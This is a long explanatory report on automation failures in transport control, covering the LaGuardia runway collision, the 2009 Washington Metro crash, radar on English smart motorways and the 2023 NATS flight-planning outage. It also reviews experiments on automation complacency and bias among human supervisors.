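None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so ASDE-X had to follow them by radar. They were waiting close together, and their radar returns kept merging and separating, so the software could not form a reliable track for any of them. Its display showed two spots instead of seven vehicles, and neither crossed onto the runway, according to AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026). Without a track for the truck, ASDE-X could not compare the truck's path with the jet's.

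The FAA had long known about this weakness. When ASDE-X was new, the agency did not allow transponders on ground vehicles because it feared they would interfere with signals from aircraft, according to AviationPros' *Ground Vehicles Not Tracked in Newest FAA System*. It later reversed its position, and ten months before the collision it sent airports *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters (VMATs)* (2025), which contained information about fitting them.

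### "Stop", but to whom?

The controller noticed his mistake without an alert, about 11 seconds after clearing the truck. His first call came nine seconds before the collision, by AIN's account of the cockpit recording. At that point Truck 1 had not reached the holding point and could probably have stopped in time. But the controller had just been talking to a Frontier Airlines crew, and he said "stop" four times before he said "Truck 1". The firefighter operating the truck's water turret heard "stop" but didn't know who it was for until he heard the truck's name. He then noticed that they were already on the runway. At 29 mph, the truck took little more than two seconds to cover the last 100 feet.

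The local controller was using two frequencies, so crews all over the airport heard him. Putting the name first would have taken him half a second and might have saved several. But that is a lot to expect of someone who has just seen a collision coming, which is a reason to have a warning inside the truck.

### Why the red lights went out

LaGuardia is one of 20 American airports with runway status lights, which work without the controller. They include runway entrance lights, set into the taxiway from the holding point to the runway, which turn red when an aircraft is about to land or take off. ASDE-X needs only the aircraft's track to switch them on, so they worked even though it could not track the truck.

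As a landing aircraft rolls along the runway, the lights at each crossing go out two to three seconds before it arrives. A vehicle standing at the holding point cannot reach the runway before the aircraft has passed, so the early switch-off is safe for it, but not for a truck already moving at 30 mph. The early switch-off is very unlikely to have caused this collision, because the truck had passed the holding point four seconds earlier, while the lights were red.

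The preliminary report does not explain why the crew drove through the red entrance lights, which mean that a vehicle should not proceed. The crew had just received permission to cross and were hurrying to an emergency. As at Überlingen, it is hard to obey a machine just after a controller has said the opposite.

### Would an alert have helped?

At Haneda the warning was correct and came more than a minute before the collision. Someone assigned to watch the display, with the authority to order a go-around, could have prevented it. It is less clear whether a warning would have prevented the LaGuardia collision. If ASDE-X had tracked the truck and used a rule like Haneda's, the alarm would have sounded when the truck passed the holding point, two seconds after the controller first called "stop". To sound before that call, the system would have had to predict from the truck's first movements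 that it was going to cross.

The controller already knew the convoy was there because he had just cleared it. He seems to have lost track of the jet, though ASDE-X was showing it correctly, and the NTSB has not established why. Transponders might have helped earlier by showing him seven labelled vehicles near the runway.

Controllers who are used to hearing an alarm when a runway is unsafe may also take silence to mean that it is safe, a form of automation bias. There is no evidence so far that this happened at LaGuardia, where the controller gave the clearance and then corrected it within seconds. But the risk is real, because the display gave no clear sign that the system could not track the convoy. A message such as "vehicles here, no collision warning available" would have been less misleading than a normal-looking screen.

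### Warning pilots and drivers directly

A warning sent directly to a driver or pilot saves the time a controller needs to notice a problem and radio somebody, and it makes clear whom the warning is for. The truck at LaGuardia had a tablet that could alert its crew when they approached a runway but could not detect an impending collision. *Program Guidance Letter (PGL) 24-01*, by Rinsler and Dermody, explains that airports can use federal money for in-vehicle systems that warn drivers. Japan is studying systems that would warn pilots in the cockpit.

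Japan is also extending runway status lights to all its major airports. The Japan Federation for Aviation Safety (JFAS, 2024) objected that the government decided to buy more of them before investigators had published even a summary of their findings. The timings partly support this objection. At LaGuardia the entrance lights came on 33 seconds before the collision. The Dash 8 at Haneda crossed the holding point about 75 seconds before it was hit, so lights with LaGuardia's timing would still have been off when it crossed. They would be more useful when an aircraft or vehicle enters the runway at the last moment. A stop bar that stays red until the controller switches it off would have been more useful at Haneda.

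Direct warnings can be wrong too, and they usually depend on the same tracks as the controller's alerts. During tests at Dallas/Fort Worth, Gertz (2007) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory recorded false tracks and sudden jumps in position that made the status lights operate wrongly. A false red light normally causes only a delay, but a delay on a busy runway can disrupt the controller's plan. According to *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* (Cooper, 2026), a false warning light slowed a takeoff at Boston in June 2026, and the confused controller put two aircraft on a collision course. If pilots and drivers receive warnings the controller cannot see, he may also keep following a plan they have already abandoned.

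### What American airports had by late 2026

In May 2026 the FAA (2026) announced $16.5 million for transponders on about 1,900 of its own vehicles. The work depends on how fast suppliers can deliver the units. The funding does not cover airport fire trucks, which belong to the airport operators. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs LaGuardia, plans to equip all its airfield vehicles, according to *FAA to equip its airport vehicles with transponders* (Shepardson, 2026). The FAA encourages other airports to do the same and offers grants, but unlike Japan, it does not require them to do so. By May more than 50 airports had expressed interest.

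The FAA is also giving surface displays to towers that had none. FAA's *Enhancing Surface Safety* lists 44 airports with ASDE-X or a similar system, and 220 more due to get a simpler one, the Surface Awareness Initiative, by 2028. By 2 September 2026 the simpler system was operating at 100 of those 220, and the FAA planned to add another 44 by the end of the year, according to its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026). More than 260 facilities had software that checks whether an arriving aircraft is lined up with the right runway, and more than 56 towers had the Runway Incursion Device, which reminds controllers that a runway is occupied.

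The reminder device most directly addresses the apparent error at LaGuardia. The new surface displays rely on ADS-B broadcasts, so a truck without a transmitter may not appear on them. If the displays are installed faster than airports equip their vehicles with transmitters, controllers could see a clear runway on the screen while a fire truck is on it.

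## Automation failures in railway, motorway and flight-planning centres

The LaGuardia controller could look out of a window for the trucks that his software had failed to track, but staff in many other control centres have no window and depend on equipment to know where traffic is or where it is going. In Washington in 2009, a railway's detection equipment failed to detect a stopped train, and automatic control drove another train into it. On English motorways without a hard shoulder, radar misses about one stopped vehicle in seven. In Britain in August 2023, flight-planning software shut down after failing to process a single route. Nobody was hurt, but the shutdown disrupted the journeys of some 700,000 passengers.

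### How a railway detects a train

The Washington Metro divides its track into about 3,000 electrical sections called track circuits, each between 39 and 1,565 feet long. A transmitter at one end feeds a coded signal into the rails, and a receiver at the other end picks it up. As long as the signal arrives, it holds a relay (an electrically operated switch) in the raised position, indicating that the section is vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal. The relay then drops, and the section counts as occupied.

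This design is meant to be fail-safe. If a wire breaks or the transmitter loses power, the signal stops, the section counts as occupied, and following trains stop. The danger is that a false signal reaches the receiver while a train is standing on the track.

The rails also carry speed commands, which set each train's speed limit based on the trains ahead. The equipment sends a command only into a section that it registers as occupied. A train that receives no command defaults to a limit of 0 mph and brakes.

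### The train that disappeared

The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how this arrangement failed near Fort Totten station on 22 June 2009. Five days earlier, a crew had replaced a component in a 738-foot circuit labelled B2-304. To make the circuit work with the new part, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, within its normal range. At that setting, an unwanted oscillation in the transmitter leaked through the metal equipment racks into the receiver, where it resembled the signal from the rails. The circuit could then report "vacant" when a train was on it. In later tests, the fault disappeared at both 30% and 60%.

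From then on the circuit failed to detect almost every train. At first this did no harm. Each train lost its speed command and began to slow, but it coasted into the next circuit, which detected it and sent a new command. On 22 June, however, train 214 entered the faulty circuit at about 25 mph instead of the permitted 45, because its driver was slowing for a train ahead. It was too slow to coast through and stopped entirely inside the circuit.

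Train 112, following under automatic control, had also stopped while the equipment could still detect train 214. At 4:57:20 p.m., train 112 received a new speed command of 55 mph and automatically accelerated into a curve. Its driver could have seen part of the stopped train from about 1,180 feet away, but all of it only from 470 feet. The NTSB calculated that if she had applied the emergency brake at 470 feet, her train would still have hit the other at about 24 mph, and if she had braked three seconds later, at about 44 mph. She did apply the brake, but nobody could establish when. The trains collided at about 49 mph, killing her and eight passengers.

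Before the train restarted, she had told her passengers that another train was ahead. She couldn't see that train from there, so she had probably inferred its presence because her own had stopped. When her train moved off again, she had equally good reason to think the track was clear. The NTSB cited research showing that people are poor at noticing failures in highly reliable automation, but closer attention would have gained her only a few seconds.

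Two other Metro drivers had avoided collisions in June 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station twice failed to detect a stopped train. Each driver saw the train ahead and braked, and they estimated that they stopped about 50 and 20 feet short of it. A driver supervising the automation could therefore prevent a collision, but only where the driver could see farther than the train's braking distance.

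### Eight thousand alarms a week

Software in Metro's operations centre compared each circuit with its neighbours. Each week it raised about 5,000 alarms for circuits reporting a train that did not seem to exist and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed to have missed one, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. Metro classed these alarms as minor, and the software deleted any that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds. The failures of circuit B2-304 produced such alarms for five days.

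False signals also created more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week on the controllers' screens. To remove them, the software deleted any train whose circuits had all shown vacant for 30 seconds, and it raised no alarm when it did so. It could therefore also delete a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting.

The NTSB concluded that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to know that a collision was coming. The board inferred the desensitization from the number of alarms and did not measure how controllers responded. In air traffic control, controllers have sometimes kept responding to true alerts among many false ones. But even if the controllers were not desensitized, the second conclusion holds, because it was unclear what they were supposed to do about alarms that vanished by themselves, and the display was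 never designed to warn of collisions.

The maintenance staff had a better chance of preventing the accident. The crew that installed the new part reported that the circuit was flickering between occupied and vacant, and the maintenance desk opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. Other technicians then tested the circuit by connecting the rails near one end to imitate a train's axle. It passed, but it would have failed the same test in the middle. Metro's engineers had discovered this weakness after the Rosslyn incidents, ordered technicians to test the middle as well, and written software to search past records for trains that circuits had failed to detect. None of the technicians investigators interviewed knew of the 2005 order, and the software was no longer in use. When engineers later checked the old records, they found that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect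 trains since at least 1988.

The NTSB's probable cause includes both the faulty circuit and Metro's failure to use the better test routinely. The alarms could also have been useful if Metro had treated them as a list of repairs. About 100 of the 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms, so fixing those circuits would have made a newly faulty one much easier to notice.

### Motorways without a hard shoulder

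National Highways, a government-owned company, has permanently turned the hard shoulder into a traffic lane on some of the English motorways it runs. It calls these roads "all lane running", one of three types of smart motorway. A driver who breaks down there and cannot reach an emergency area has to stop in a lane that other vehicles are using.

Roadside radar should detect a stopped vehicle and alert an operator in a regional operations centre. The operator finds the vehicle on camera, closes the lane by putting a red X on the overhead signs, lowers the speed limit and sends a patrol. According to Highways Magazine's *Stopped vehicle detection hits target but 85% of testing data unusable*, in the year to August 2023 patrols in four of six regions arrived in less than 10 minutes on average. For most of that wait, the stranded driver's main protection is the red X, which works only if other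 drivers obey it.

National Highways requires the radar to detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles. In 2022 the radar detected only 67.5%, and no region met the requirement. Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'* (2022) reported these findings from the first assessment by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which monitors National Highways. The company then changed the software. The table shows the results ORR published from the first sites tested afterwards, and the national results from ORR's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026).

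| | Stopped vehicles detected | Alerts with no stopped vehicle | Average time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 80% | Under 15% | 20 seconds or less |
| 2023, first three schemes | 91–97% | 1–10% | 5.8–9.7 seconds |
| 2024, 12 schemes | 86% | 6% | 12.9 seconds |
| 2025, 25 schemes | 85% | 5% | 16.2 seconds |

The first three schemes performed unusually well. When National Highways tested more schemes in 2023, one in four missed the detection requirement, and the worst detected 66% of stopped vehicles, according to Highways Magazine. In 2024 a third of the schemes tested missed it (Ames (2025), in *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests*), and in 2025 six of 25 did. The M1 between junctions 13 and 16 has missed the requirement three years running. Its 2025 result of 76% is based on only 29 stopped vehicles, and National Highways attributed the two earlier failures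 to separate equipment faults that it had since fixed.

Detection took 16.2 seconds on average, but there were some long delays. In the 2025 tests, the radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles, and 88% of those detections came within 20 seconds. So only about 75% of all the stopped vehicles produced an alert within 20 seconds. A car travelling at 70 mph covers more than 600 metres in that time, and the operator still has to find the stopped vehicle on camera and close the lane.

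Operators have good reason to check each alert, because only about one in 20 is false, a far smaller share than among conflict alerts in American control centres. The share is low partly because stopped vehicles are common. The tests found an average of 37 on each scheme in 24 hours.

### When the equipment is out of service

In 2025 the radar was available 98.7% of the time, just above its target of 98%. The remaining 1.3% is nearly five days a year for an average installation. The operator also needs working cameras and signs. National Highways started a £105 million programme to make these and its queue detectors available 97% of the time by March 2025, but ORR reported that they had reached 95% by January 2026, with the work still unfinished. According to ORR's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance*, the company has also had trouble with its contracts for spare parts and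 repairs. It plans to spend £46 million replacing cameras on smart motorways but has no plan to upgrade them, as the government had expected it to do (Ames (2026), in *National Highways bins smart motorway camera upgrade*).

Outages are worse when they affect several kinds of equipment at once. A power cut can disable both the radar and the cameras that operators would use in its place. Electricity companies do not have to warn National Highways about planned cuts to unmetered supplies, so National Highways has been moving to metered ones. More outages are now predictable, which gives staff time to arrange other protection. In 2024, safety systems on part of the M62 were out for more than 28 days, according to GB News' *Tech failures on major motorways caused huge delays last year*.

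### Are these roads more dangerous?

In 2022 John Larkinson, ORR's chief executive, said in TransportXtra's *Safety targets being missed on smart motorways ORR finds* that smart motorways were as safe as the motorways they had replaced, but that more vehicles broke down in live lanes. National Highways' analysis of casualties up to 2024, published in March 2026, found much the same differences between road types as before. The company has added protection since the early criticism, and lists radar on every all-lane-running motorway, more than 700 signs giving the distance to the next emergency stopping place, and cameras that catch drivers who ignore a red X. By March 2025 it had also built 151 more emergency areas.

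The latest casualty figures cover all of England's motorways and major A-roads together, so they do not settle the question. On these roads, 1,931 people were killed or seriously injured in 2024, 1% more than in 2023, while traffic grew by about as much. The rate of 19.9 per billion miles equalled the lowest on record outside the pandemic year of 2020. ORR does not expect firm conclusions before 2028 on whether the safety measures have made stops in live lanes fewer and shorter.

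Critics worry more about the people who break down. Nicholas Lyes of the RAC, a motoring organisation, called stopping in a live lane "terrifying enough" even without a radar failure (RAC's *Safety on smart motorways needs to be addressed urgently in 2023*). In April 2023 the government cancelled all new smart motorways, citing cost and drivers' lack of confidence.

The two positions are compatible, because a road can have the same casualty rate as before while most drivers are safer and those who break down are in more danger. The overall rate is the better guide to whether people should avoid these roads, and so far it gives them little reason to. But it does not excuse missed vehicles, because National Highways removed the hard shoulder where those drivers would have stopped and offered the radar as part of the replacement.

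### One flight plan, two stopped systems

On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, the flight-planning system at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, stopped working. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the national regulator, appointed an independent panel, whose final report is titled *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure*.

Before an aircraft enters British airspace, controllers need to know its identity, route and requested height. Airlines send their flight plans to Eurocontrol, which checks them and passes them to NATS. Software there extracts the British part of each route for the controllers' system.

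At 08:32 that morning, the software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A route is a list of named positions called waypoints, and some waypoints share a name. This route contained two waypoints called DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and one at Deauville in northern France.

The software compared the airline's plan with a more detailed version of the route from Eurocontrol. It found where the aircraft would enter British airspace, but the airline's plan did not list the exit point, which the rules allow plans to omit. The software then searched the airline's plan for the waypoints that came after the exit in the detailed version. When it reached DVL, meaning Deauville, it matched the name to Devils Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave British airspace there, thousands of miles before entering it.

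The software could not extract a British section from such a route, so it shut down, as its designers intended when it might otherwise pass wrong data to controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software, and shut down too, all in less than 20 seconds. A backup that runs the same software helps when a machine breaks, but not when the software cannot handle an input.

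Controllers still had their radar and radios. They also had flight details for the next four hours, because plans normally reach NATS about four hours before an aircraft enters British airspace. That gave engineers until about 12:30 to restore the system before controllers ran short of information about arriving traffic.

NATS missed the deadline and did not restore automatic processing until the afternoon. According to Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024), an engineer at the centre began checks immediately, but 34 minutes passed before anyone contacted a more senior colleague, who was working remotely and had trouble logging in. That delay took up about a seventh of the time available.

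In the meantime, staff entered plans by hand. They could manage about 60 an hour, while the software normally handled several hundred, so NATS restricted the number of flights. Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* reports that 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled. Another 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and about 300,000 had shorter delays.

### Failing silently and failing by stopping

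Metro's faulty circuit caused almost no disruption for five days, then contributed to nine deaths. The NATS software failure caused enormous disruption within hours but no injuries. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way fits both cases, because an obvious failure gives people a reason to slow the traffic before anyone is in danger.

Silent failures usually come to light only if somebody compares the machine's output with independent evidence. National Highways checks its radar by counting the vehicles it missed in 24 hours of camera footage. Metro had software for making such comparisons but stopped using it. Sometimes an outsider exposes the fault, as in 2025, when a driver's challenge to a speeding offence on the M5 led National Highways to discover that some cameras were not responding properly to changes in the variable speed limit (Ames (2026), in *Speed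 camera go-slow continues*). The fault affected 154 cameras, and in November 2026 the Home Office withdrew its approval of the model (Jervis (2026), in *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*).

Stopping was safer for NATS than guessing, but the software stopped far more than it needed to. It could have set aside the one flight plan it could not process, alerted someone to deal with it by hand and continued with the rest. That would have protected controllers from wrong data equally well. A complete shutdown makes sense only when the fault may have corrupted everything else.

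Stopping is also less useful on a motorway. If the radar fails, traffic keeps moving at full speed, and drivers may not know that they have lost a protection. Operators can know about an outage, but they get no sign when working radar misses a car.

### Working by hand

When automation stops, the usual fallback is for people to do its work, but they can rarely do as much of it. The NATS figures show how quickly the difference builds up. Suppose 300 plans arrive each hour and staff can enter 60:

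growth of the backlog = 300 − 60 = 240 plans an hour

After four hours, 960 flight plans would be waiting. If those aircraft flew anyway, controllers would have to get their details by radio while keeping other aircraft apart. NATS avoided this by cutting the number of flights, which caused delays but made manual working safe.

Metro also had such a fallback. After the near collisions in 2005, its engineers immediately put the faulty section under *absolute block*, which allows only one train at a time between two fixed points. Employees at each end confirm that a train has left before the operations centre lets the next one in. Absolute block is much slower than automatic control, but it does not depend on the track circuits. Metro used it again at Fort Totten after the collision.

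Metro also ordered its drivers to take over the accelerator and brakes throughout the system, and did not begin to restore automatic driving until December 2024. Manual driving was a weaker protection against lost trains because drivers still received speed limits based on the same track circuits, and a driver going round the same curve at 55 mph would have had the same short view ahead. Manual driving can safely replace detection only if the train can stop within the distance its driver can see. Metro's rules applied this principle to trains without speed commands, which needed permission to move and could not exceed 14 mph.

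The motorway equivalent would be to lower the speed limit or close the former hard shoulder to traffic whenever the radar is out. Both measures cause congestion, and both are hard to carry out if the same failure has disabled the signs.

Reducing traffic takes time, so the decision has to come early, while flights can still be held at the gate. Aircraft already in the air have to land somewhere. The panel on the NATS failure made 34 recommendations, and The Independent (2024) reports that they included reviewing the company's contingency plans and giving airlines and airports earlier notice of possible disruption. NATS had four hours of stored plans that morning, and the longer it waited for a repair, the less time airlines had to keep aircraft on the ground.

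## Experiments on why supervisors miss automation failures

Experimenters ask people to supervise simulated automation, make it fail without warning, and compare the results with those of people who had different automation or none. These experiments are a close substitute for rerunning the day of the Metro collision with a more attentive controller to see if it would have ended differently.

### Steady automation and other work to do

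Much of the later research builds on an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) described in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered to stay on target and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants had to step in when the software missed one. For some of them, the software detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

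After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. On average, they detected about 33% of the failures, compared with 82% for the other group. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected almost all the failures, whether the reliability was constant or varied.

The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work and the automation behaved steadily. Fitts and Bainbridge had worried mostly about supervisors who were bored, rather than busy as these people were.

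### Missing warnings and wrong advice

Licensed controllers are prone to the same problem. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots choose more of their own routes. Software warned the controllers of coming conflicts. When the software was reliable, they performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than without it. Eye tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often.

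This is the most relevant of the older experiments because the participants were professional controllers. It shows that a trained controller can do worse with an aid than without one. It can't show how often that would happen at work, since the finding comes from one simulated conflict.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured two forms of automation bias separately. An *error of omission* is missing an event because the computer did not report it, and an *error of commission* is following the computer's wrong advice. Eighty students flew a simulated flight, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the same events among students without it. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed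 it about two-thirds of the time.

The students could have caught every error, because the instruments were always correct and they had been trained to use them. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that experts and teams also make both kinds of error, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

### More help, slower recovery

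In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how people perform after automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, software that applies a specialist's rules, set to one of several levels, from giving advice to deciding everything alone. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand, and the delay was longest after full automation. Those who had relied on the system knew the basic facts of the situation about as well as the others, but understood less of what the facts meant.

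By 2014 there were enough such experiments for Onnasch and colleagues to combine 18 of them. The experiments measured different things in different units, so the researchers compared rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and by how well people performed, then calculated Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, the formula is:

tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

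A tau of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

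Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The averages show the effect's direction but not its size, because the ranking discards how large each difference was. They also obscure disagreement among the 11 experiments on awareness, four of which found that more automation had no effect and two that it helped.

The best-known result of the analysis is that the damage is greatest when automation goes from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. Six experiments compared systems on either side of that line, but only two measured performance after a breakdown, for which the tau was −0.90. Both came from the same Berlin group, which included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The idea is plausible, but much less well established than a tau of −0.90 makes it look. If it is right, automation of risky tasks should be limited more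 strictly than the National Research Council recommended, because the council's limit allows level 4, where the computer already suggests a solution.

A newer and much larger experiment gives the idea moderate support. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, software highlighted pairs of aircraft converging at the same height, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

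Students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than students who had highlighting instead. An airliner at 480 knots covers 1.6 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the usual separation. But the two groups resolved a similar share of the missed conflicts, and the students with highlighting intervened more often when there was no conflict.

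Highlighting can also mislead. In a related experiment at the University of Western Australia, 192 people supervised automation that failed only once. When software that resolved conflicts missed one but separate highlighting still marked the two aircraft, people noticed the conflict 23.6 seconds sooner than those without highlighting, and slightly fewer missed it. When the highlighting failed too, the share who missed the conflict was 15 percentage points higher than among people who had never had highlighting. The share was 42 points higher when highlighting was the only automation and it failed. People had apparently stopped looking at aircraft that weren't highlighted. A second layer of automation therefore helps only if it doesn't fail together with the first, as NATS also found with its backup.

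### Why people miss the failure

The simplest explanation is that people move their attention to other tasks. This fits well with the 1993 experiment, in which detection recovered when the other tasks were gone, and with the eye tracking of controllers. But if that were the whole explanation, the people who monitored least should have done best at their other tasks. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates filled in a questionnaire about their tendency to rely on machines and then did two 40-minute sessions of a similar flight task. Those with high scores were instead worse at both monitoring the automation and steering by hand.

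Learned trust may explain why the problem takes 20 minutes to develop. Each time someone checks the machine and finds nothing wrong, checking seems less worthwhile. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) shows that the problem can arise without laziness. A simple simulated network, which learns by strengthening and weakening connections, reproduced the basic result of the 1993 experiment and the benefit of varying the machine's reliability.

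Self-reported trust is a less dependable guide. In an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, people reacted more slowly to missed conflicts as their trust rose, especially those who trusted the software most. The 2025 experiment did not replicate this. For each point that a person's trust rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a missed conflict were 1.36 times as high. The researchers suggest that trust can also reflect a better sense of what the software will get right.

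Automation failures are harder to notice when they are rare. The National Research Council reported that controllers are poor at detecting unexpected, infrequent events and tend to see what they expect. The effect of rarity is also hard to study, because an experiment with realistically rare failures may get only one observation from each participant.

The results of Endsley and Kiris suggest passive processing, in which a person sees the information but does little with it. A controller who works out which aircraft should climb has to consider each aircraft's speed and route and the traffic above it, while one who reads that the software has sent an aircraft up does not. People also tend to remember information better when they have produced it themselves. This explanation implies that designing systems to make supervisors look at the screen more often may not be enough.

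Each of these explanations can also apply to a busy supervisor. In the 2025 experiment, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point of workload above the person's own average, and by a factor of 1.40 for each extra point of fatigue. Fatigue is an everyday concern in some of this work. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of people who search for undersea threats, notes that they deploy and monitor autonomous vehicles at sea before they begin inspecting the images.

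### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove that someone checked too little. Anyone watching several things must look away from each some of the time, so even a perfect schedule of checks will miss some failures. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for accident investigators, quotes their argument that calling such behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect the signal.

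A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that each check costs one unit of effort taken from other work, that failures come once an hour, and that each minute a failure goes unnoticed costs 30 units. Someone who checks every T minutes finds a failure after T ÷ 2 minutes on average, so:

cost per minute = 1 ÷ T + (1 ÷ 60) × 30 × (T ÷ 2)

The best interval between checks, T, is 2 minutes. If failures come only once in 100 hours, the best interval becomes 20 minutes. A supervisor who checks that often will take ten minutes, on average, to notice a failure, and will look complacent to an investigator who knows only about the delay.

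The objection applies to most of the experiments above, which counted missed failures without working out how often people should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to work this out for a flight simulation with one automated task, by calculating the best way to divide attention and applying the result to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than they could have, which is some evidence of real complacency. But in this model the best schedule was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike in the calculation above, so the conclusion depends heavily on the costs that the modellers chose.

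The standard is even harder to set at work, because nobody knows exactly how reliable a complicated system is. The National Research Council warned against trusting precise-looking reliability figures such as 0.997. It gave the example of a construction worker with a digger who cut the power to New York's approach control centre, a failure that no analyst would have predicted.

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency replaces one label with another without breaking the behaviour down into anything measurable. An operator is said to have missed a failure because he was complacent, but the only evidence of his complacency is that he missed it, so nothing could prove the explanation wrong. Researchers who defended the field replied that many experiments support related ideas such as situation awareness and trust. This is true but only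 partly answers a complaint about complacency. In *The ironies of human factors* (2024), Hollnagel and Dekker widened their criticism, tracing the trouble to a habit of treating people as components of a machine that they say began with Newton and the eighteenth-century writer La Mettrie.

*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later paper by Dekker, takes a middle position. It accepts that blaming a "broken" person explains little, but keeps the idea of awareness and applies it to the whole system of people and equipment. Überlingen fits this view well, because the technicians, the Boeing's crew and Karlsruhe's controllers each knew something that the Zurich controller needed to know.

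The critics are right about how investigators often use the word "complacency", and their complaint also applies to the NTSB's remark about the supervisor in Washington. Their criticism of the laboratory work is less convincing. Experimenters can avoid circular reasoning by measuring how much people check before a failure happens and using that to predict who will miss it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came close to doing this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. They gave 24 people a simulated process plant and a computer that diagnosed faults, and recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. People generally looked up less than they needed to verify the diagnosis, and those who later accepted a false one were among the people who had checked least.

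To settle the argument with Moray and Inagaki, an experiment would also have to tell participants how often the machine fails and how serious the consequences of each error are, and then vary both. If people adjusted their checking to match, their misses would result from sensible priorities. If they still checked too little, it would be fair to call them complacent. Eye tracking could show whether they had looked straight at the failure and still missed it, which would point to passive processing. Eye-tracking methods are improving. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, published in 2026, distinguishes the eye movements of people who have disengaged from a supervisory task from those of people whose vigilance is declining.

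### Remedies that experimenters have tried

Bahner and colleagues let half of their participants experience computer failures during training and only warned the rest that failures could happen. Those who had experienced failures checked the computer's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Training with failures is the cheapest remedy, and it can be added to the simulator sessions that controllers already have. However, the experiment was small, and the effect of one training day may not last through years of working with reliable automation.

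Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the same kind of flight simulation as in 1993, but gave the monitoring task back to some participants for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. These participants then detected more automation failures than people whose automation had run throughout. Returning the task to everyone helped about as much as returning it only to those who had been monitoring badly. The 2000 network model also reproduced the benefit of returning control from time to time. This remedy has the clearest laboratory support, but it requires that traffic be light enough for people to handle manually, and it adds handovers that can go wrong.

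Software could take over more work when a controller is overloaded and give work back when the controller's attention drifts, but it would need a reliable warning sign to do this. Partly to find one, Griffiths and colleagues asked their students about workload, fatigue, trust and engagement every three minutes. Workload and fatigue predicted missed conflicts in 2025, but workload had predicted nothing in their earlier experiment, and the earlier result for fatigue did not replicate. Until these measures predict misses consistently, a system that relies on them could easily shift work at the wrong moment.

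McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 professional pilots a simulated aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Those who also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their response when it wasn't working. This is encouraging, particularly because the participants were professionals. But such a display can only show uncertainty that the software detects. It could have helped with the missing alert at Zurich and the untracked trucks at LaGuardia only if the software had detected its own gaps.

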